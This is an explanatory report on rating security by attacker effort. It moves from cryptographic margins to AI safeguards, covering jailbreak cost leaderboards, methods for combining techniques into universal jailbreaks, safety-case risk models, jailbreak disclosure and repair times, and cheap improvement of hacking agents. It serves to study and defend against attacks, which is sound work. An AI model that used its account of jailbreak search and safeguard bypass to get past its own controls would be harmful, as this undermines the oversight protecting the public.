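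If the weaknesses have always existed, the affected systems were never as strong as their ratings, and only people's knowledge of the weaknesses changed. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a chapter on the difference between safety and security, makes the same distinction. A dangerous state of a machine may occur with a certain frequency, but the chance of harm from a security vulnerability depends on who knows about it. A vulnerability nobody knows about does no harm, so it doesn't show up in the failure record.

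The companies plan to replace the affected algorithms with "post-quantum" cryptography standardized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These standards rest on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Three days before, eight companies including Amazon, Apple and Google had backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

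Until a system switches, its security depends partly on nobody else finding the same weaknesses, or at least a practical way to use them. Relying on this means forecasting what attackers will do, which cryptographic ratings were supposed to make unnecessary. The two companies clearly don't want to rely on it for long. They note that other laboratories are also making progress, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

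Switching to a new encryption algorithm doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded, because the attacker can read them after learning to break the old algorithm. An organisation whose secrets must last ten years therefore has to replace an algorithm ten years before somebody breaks it, and allow time for the replacement itself.

### Preparing for a rating to expire

Engineers who expect their ratings to fail eventually can leave a safety margin. If the shortcut that reduced 2^128 steps to 2^64 takes the square root of the work, it would still leave 2^128 steps against a cipher with 2^256 keys, and those would again take 10^13 years. Such margins require little extra computation in cryptography. AES also scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptanalysts test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The gap between the best attack and the full cipher gives users some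 warning, although a really new method could close it all at once.

Margins are harder to build when nobody can tell how much stronger a defence has become. For example, doubling the number of guards at a plant may do nothing against an attack by aircraft.

The cryptographic switch also shows the value of replaceable parts. Cryptographers developed the post-quantum standards because they feared quantum computers, and the standards were ready when AI models that find mathematical weaknesses turned out to be a danger too. An organisation will switch faster if it knows where it uses each algorithm and can change it without rebuilding everything around it. There may be no practical way to switch if it wrote a single algorithm into thousands of devices.

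Layered defences help while an old algorithm is being replaced. Many systems now combine the old algorithm with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. ISAGCA calls the general principle defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection and detection that an attacker has to get through unnoticed. Layers that share a weakness add less protection than independent ones. ISAGCA warns about single vulnerabilities that compromise more than one layer, and the Common Criteria manual notes that one vulnerability may make another easier to exploit. A product with several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may therefore deserve a lower rating than any of them would get alone.

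Monitoring and fast repair work differently, since they allow the defence to be weak as long as it isn't weak for too long. The safe with the alarm follows a simple rule:

time to break in > time to detect + time to respond

An owner can satisfy the rule with a stronger safe, a better alarm or closer guards. The Common Criteria manual applies the same reasoning to a secret key that its owner changes every week. If an attack on the key takes two weeks, the attacker never has enough time, and the evaluator treats the weakness as impossible to exploit. If somebody cuts the attack to three days, the owner has to change the key at least every three days. The rule sets in advance how fast the defender must be, but it depends on detection, because guards can't respond to a burglary that sets off no alarm.

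### Judgement and probability

The obvious objection to all these ratings is that they depend largely on expert judgment. The Common Criteria manual states that its point values are "not mathematically proven". Small differences of opinion can also change a result. The attack on the device that scored 21 took two months. An evaluator who thought one month would be enough would score it 18 and rate the device's weakness Moderate instead of High.

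Requirements that depend on judgement are also open to pressure. Somebody has to decide how many attackers a nuclear plant must be able to fight off, and each extra one costs the plant's owner money. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long campaigned for stricter nuclear security, says the industry fought the stronger requirements from the start. In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners agreed that the agency would stop running the mock attacks. By 2028 plant owners will lead the exercises while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC (2026) says its changes will keep security robust and let plants use their resources better. Lyman thinks owners will be able to tilt the exercises in their favour. If he is right, plants will pass more often without becoming safer,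 and the pass rates before and after 2028 won't be comparable.

A rating also doesn't measure how likely harm is. Two products may both resist attackers of Moderate potential, while one guards a bank and the other guards something nobody wants. An official dividing a budget between them needs to know how many attackers of each kind there are. The Common Criteria manual doesn't try to provide those numbers. It considers attackers' motivation, but concludes that a probability of attack is difficult to derive from motivation except at the extremes.

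This second objection is correct, and better scoring wouldn't answer it. The usual reply is that nobody has good attack probabilities for rare, deliberate harms anyway, and that a conditional claim is better than a guess because people can test it and tell what would make it stop applying.

Testers can check in an afternoon the claim that a safe withstands 30 minutes of attack with certain tools, and a single success refutes it. Cryptography allows the clearest tests. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The author finds the AES result much harder to check, because it only makes an impractical attack somewhat faster. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that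 the theorem means what people think it means.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because mock attackers, safe-breakers and cryptanalysts can try only the attacks they think of. The Swedish defence agency FMV observes that evaluators typically don't recognise weaknesses that only a very strong attacker could exploit, so it asks them to report only those in the next band above the one they tested. The rating is therefore a reasonable guide to security against attackers of the stated kind, but close to worthless for stronger ones.

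The second advantage depends on people finding out that a condition has failed. The aircraft attacks of September 2001 were public, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses they had found. A hostile government that found those weaknesses first would probably have kept them secret. The affected algorithms would then have kept their ratings, and their owners would have had no reason to hurry.

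## Do effort and cost measures work better for AI safeguards?

A safe is rated by how many minutes it can withstand a specified set of tools. An AI model could similarly be rated by the time or money an attacker needs to get past its safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, published dollar figures of this kind for leading models from four companies.

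### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built the tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. They wrote software that combines the techniques into complete attacks. They drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber.

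To save money, Timm and colleagues tested the attacks in three rounds, separately for each model and domain. The first round used eight requests. If an attack succeeded on at least half of them, they tested it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on half of those too, they tested it on the full set of 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any domain.

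| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 (estimate) |

The first two costs are FAR.AI's total spending on the random attacks divided by the number that worked. They imply that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, so most of the difference in cost per successful attack comes from how many attacks worked.

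The totals understate the expert's effect because the expert's pool of attacks was half the size. With the expert, the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini.

The cost of a jailbreak also differs between domains. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A separate filter may explain the difference. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests to Grok 4.5 without any jailbreak, the service rejected more than 80% of those about biology before the model could answer, but none of those about explosives or hacking. A buyer therefore could not infer from Grok's improved biology safeguards that its safeguards in other domains had improved.

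The counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic judges with human labels on 600 answers. The judges missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those error rates hold for every attack, one that really works on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average and miss the 75% bar. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the bar on average.

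### What the price depends on

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, not 63. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tests candidates one at a time, screens each one cheaply, checks the promising ones thoroughly, and stops at the first universal jailbreak. Roughly:

cost = price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

Suppose that an attempt costs four cents and that one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak. The attacker makes eight attempts with each candidate, and one candidate in ten passes this screen. Those that pass get another 95 attempts, because Timm and colleagues calculate that it takes 103 to be reasonably sure. That averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, and the expected cost is

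$0.04 × 50 × 17.5 = $35

The full formula also corrects for working jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another. Ten versions of one idea are harder to come across than ten different ideas, so the correction raises the cost.

The formula still contains a success frequency. The attacker has to try 50 candidates because 2% of them work. Now suppose an expert picks the candidates, so that half of them work and 60% pass the screen. The attacker then needs two candidates on average, with 65 attempts each, and the cost falls to about $5, even though the safeguards are the same. Like an attack success rate, the dollar figure depends on both the safeguards and how the attacks are produced. It also depends on the developer's prices, so halving them would make the safeguards appear half as strong.

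Even for the same attacks, the cost estimate depends heavily on how it is calculated. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, the formula gives $206, or $954 without the cheap screen. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, the cost of an average find. It also states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, although the tests found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

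The ranking of the models is much steadier than the prices. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two cost much more. They advise people without FAR.AI's software to treat the figures as a comparison between models rather than as real prices.

Timm and colleagues applied the engineers' 3/n rule to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of 1,000 random attacks succeeded, so the upper limit on the success rate is 0.3%, and an attacker would need more than 333 attempts on average. They estimate that this would cost more than $14,200. This minimum applies only to attackers who draw at random from the same pool of attacks.

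The pool contained no attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left these out because they were too expensive to run on such a scale, while acknowledging that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was explicit that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

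Skilled people have found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 much more cheaply. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the release, some of them within hours. If an expert took eight hours at $200 an hour, the labour would cost $1,600, about a ninth of FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200. OpenAI had mitigated the reported attacks before FAR.AI tested the released model, so the two results are consistent. But the institute expected further testing to turn up similar methods, so $14,200 is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would have to spend.

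### From effort to risk

To judge whether its safeguards are strong enough, a developer needs to know both how much money or effort it takes to break them and how many attackers would give up before spending that much. Clymer and colleagues try to estimate the number who would give up in their safety case, which the AI Security Institute helped to write.

The hypothetical developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Paid testers try to get answers past the safeguards, and the developer plots how many answers each tester has obtained against the time spent. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds a time penalty, because an actual ban would stop them from finding weaknesses. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and this time determines the size of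 the penalty. Testing safeguards separately is feasible. OpenAI, for example, has let the AI Security Institute switch off some of its protections to examine the others.

The results go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the AI adds. It concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

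- A novice needs answers to 120 requests and can make use of two a day, so the project takes 60 days without safeguards.
- According to the testers' results, getting 120 answers past the safeguards takes another 90 days.
- Experts expect 50 serious attempts a year. They think that 20% of these people would persist for 60 days, but only 2% for 150 days.
- Anyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of causing the harm.

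Without safeguards, the developer should expect 50 × 20% × 10% = 1 success a year. With them, it should expect 50 × 2% × 10% = 0.1. If there would be 0.04 successes a year without the AI model, the model with its safeguards adds 0.06. The developer can release the model if its threshold is 0.1.

The testers keep looking for jailbreaks after the release. They may search the internet for them and buy them on the black market, as real attackers could, and outsiders can submit jailbreaks for a reward. Each discovery changes the estimate of the time needed, and therefore of the risk. If the risk is forecast to reach the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. The developer can therefore act on a tester's discovery before anyone has caused harm, whereas if it relied on a count of past breaches, it would have to wait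 for breaches to happen.

Suppose somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and the extra 90 days disappear. The expected number of successes rises to one a year, but not immediately, because a novice still needs 60 days even with the jailbreak. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a month is enough time for repairs.

The design is poorly suited to crimes that can be carried out quickly. A person who needs only three answers and an afternoon of work may finish before the developer hears of the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues describe the month as arbitrary and leave harms that take only a few requests as an open problem.

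### Keeping the estimate up to date

The safety case is better at updating some of its inputs than others:

| Input | What could make it out of date | How the developer updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get past the safeguards | New jailbreaks, new versions of the model | Continuous testing and rewards for reports |
| Time to replace a banned account | Cheaper stolen accounts | One test for each set of identity checks |
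| Number of serious attempts | Publicity, attackers arriving from other models | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers persist | Software that does the tedious work | Expert judgement |
| Chance of harm without the model | Better open models and other tools | Expert judgement |
| Time the developer needs for repairs | Weaknesses that are harder to fix | Assumed to be at most a month |

New evidence arrives steadily only for the first input, and the others can change without any tester noticing. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute advises developers to keep revisiting their assumptions, partly because steps that don't involve AI may also become easier.

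The fifth input can make safeguards look stronger when they haven't changed. Suppose a new open model raises the number of successes people could achieve without the developer's model from 0.04 to 0.09 a year. If the total with the developer's model stays at 0.1, the harm that model adds falls from 0.06 to 0.01. It's reasonable to use the lower figure when deciding whether to release the model, but the developer shouldn't treat the drop as evidence about its safeguards.

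Ratings on Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks can also change over time. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily attackers can obtain it. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software vulnerability. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero. A rating can also rise if an obscure technique becomes public. Developers can use such a scale to decide what to fix first, but each score needs a date.

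### How quickly do developers repair weaknesses?

Repair time should be the easiest of these inputs to measure, because the developer does the repairs itself. The difficulty is deciding when to start counting. Suppose attackers use a jailbreak 50 times a day, and the developer hears of it after 30 days and fixes it two days later. Attackers will have used it 1,600 times. Fixing it in one day instead of two would have prevented 50 of those uses, while hearing of it after ten days instead of 30 would have prevented 1,000. A developer that counts only from the day it receives a report can therefore record a short repair time even when attackers have had weeks to use the jailbreak.

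Bug bounties, which reward people for reports, are supposed to shorten the wait. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five questions about biology. Only accepted applicants could take part, and they could test only in the Codex desktop application from 28 April to 27 July, so jailbreaks found later or on the ChatGPT website didn't qualify.

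People who find a jailbreak outside such a program may have nobody to tell. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, offer specific ways to report jailbreaks. For chemical, biological and nuclear topics, both companies require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements that restrict publication even after a fix. Anthropic has a more open channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from any programs they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

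Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks themselves and would gain from better terms. Google bases its policy on the view that such fixes are long-term work that a disclosure program wouldn't help with. They disagree with Google because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. SpaceXAI got rid of every biology jailbreak in FAR.AI's collection in one version, from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. This is some evidence for Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view, though it doesn't show how long the work took.

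Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives dates for one repair. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the model off for everyone. On 30 June it announced a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and access resumed the next day. The think tank CNAS (2026) writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

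The public could use the technique for about three days, and the new filter was ready 18 days after the government's order. Anthropic doesn't say when the Amazon researchers found the technique, so the time from discovery to repair is unknown. Shutting down the model ended the risk much sooner than waiting for the repair would have, but it also cut off all the model's users.

It is also unclear how much there was to repair. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in the report. The new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. The 99% figure refers to one technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter stops variations. A developer could shorten its reported repair times by counting a weakness as fixed as soon as the original prompt fails.

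The companies' other documents from 2026 describe how they make repairs but give little information about how long the repairs take. According to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. It had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned to continue after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, adds that the company checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier tests. Neither summary gives a repair time. Anthropic promises to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed them, but this promise does not include a deadline for finishing the work.

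Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to collect reports, pass them to every affected company and publish how long each model takes to fix. Computer security has had such an organisation, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released a tool that sends the centre reports about AI models.

The price of a jailbreak can be much more informative when the developer repairs jailbreaks quickly. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and the developer fixes each one a week after its first use. The novice who needs 60 days of answers would then need nine jailbreaks, costing $126,000 in total, more than four times the budget that Clymer and colleagues assume. If the developer repaired nothing, one jailbreak would be enough. This calculation assumes each new jailbreak costs as much as the first. If a small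 change to the first jailbreak gets past the repair, the other eight may cost almost nothing.

### Does effort last longer than frequency?

Unlike a count of breaches, a measure of effort doesn't change merely because more people attack. FAR.AI's results also suggest that comparisons of effort can carry over from one kind of attacker to another. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of domain and weaker model by how often the random attacks succeeded, then by how often the expert's attacks did. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore have used the low-effort random test to predict where an expert would do best. But the expert chose from the same 67 techniques, so the agreement may not extend to attackers who invent their own.

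The absolute amount of effort is less likely to last. The AI Security Institute was counting experts' hours when it reported that jailbreaking a newer system had taken 40 times as long. If a jailbreak takes an expert seven hours and an AI agent then learns to do nine tenths of the work, the expert needs only 42 minutes, although the safeguards are the same. The attacker has to pay for the agent's computing instead, but there is no standard way to add computing to human labour, as the researchers at Chalmers found in 1993. Developers already use machines to look for jailbreaks, as OpenAI's automated search shows, and attackers who can afford the computing can do the same.

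Publishing a jailbreak lowers the average effort even faster. If one person spends $14,000 on finding a jailbreak and 99 others spend $10 each on learning to use it, the average cost is about $150. Rating the safeguard at $14,000 would greatly overstate the cost to everyone but the first attacker.

Copying isn't always so easy. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques they used because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. A copier may therefore need some skill to adapt an old idea. The price after publication lies somewhere between $10 and $14,000, depending largely on whether the developer has blocked the idea or only the wording.

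Attackers can also become more capable after they get past the safeguards. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how cheaply an AI agent's hacking ability could be improved. They tested an agent using an open model, Qwen2.5 32B Coder, on 36 exercises from a competition for high school students. It solved 58% of them on average in a single run. They then tried to improve it using eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, with no help from people or stronger models.

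That was enough to raise the agent's success rate by more than 40%, to over 81%. They tried five methods, including repeated attempts, longer attempts and training the model on 33 of its own successful runs. Having the model revise its instructions after each failure worked best within the budget. Each further increase in the number or length of attempts helped less.

In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei uses a bubble to represent everything an attacker could turn a released model into with a given amount of computing. A test before release measures the model as it is that day, but the bubble can grow even if the model stays the same.

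The study measured the ability to attack, not the failure of safeguards, so it doesn't show that jailbreaks become easier. Its result bears on a different part of the safety case, the chance that someone who gets the answers goes on to cause harm. In the invented example, that chance was 10%. If attackers raised it by the same 40%, to 14%, the expected number of successes would go from 0.1 to 0.14 a year. Even with no increase in jailbreaks, the harm the model adds would rise from 0.06 to 0.1, reaching the developer's threshold.

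The 40% figure may not apply directly. The model is weak and the exercises are easy by current standards, and an agent that already solves nearly everything has little room to improve. Hacking also gives unusually clear feedback, since an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again. A novice following instructions for a biological weapon would have much more trouble telling a good answer from a bad one.

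Wei and colleagues also found that whether attackers can improve with little effort depends on whether they can start over. An attacker can practise on a copy of a program as often as necessary, but not on a login page that locks the account after a few failures. A downloaded AI model is more like the copied program, while a hosted AI service that reliably suspends suspicious accounts is more like the login page. Estimates of effort should therefore be more reliable for the hosted service, as long as new accounts stay hard to get.

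For tests of hacking ability, Wei and colleagues recommend giving the agent more attempts and steps until its results stop improving, and showing that they have stopped. A developer could do the same when estimating jailbreaking effort, and publish success rates at several budgets, such as $100, $1,000 and $10,000. When attacks become cheaper, users could look up the result for a larger budget, but they would still have no figure for a method that no tester had tried.
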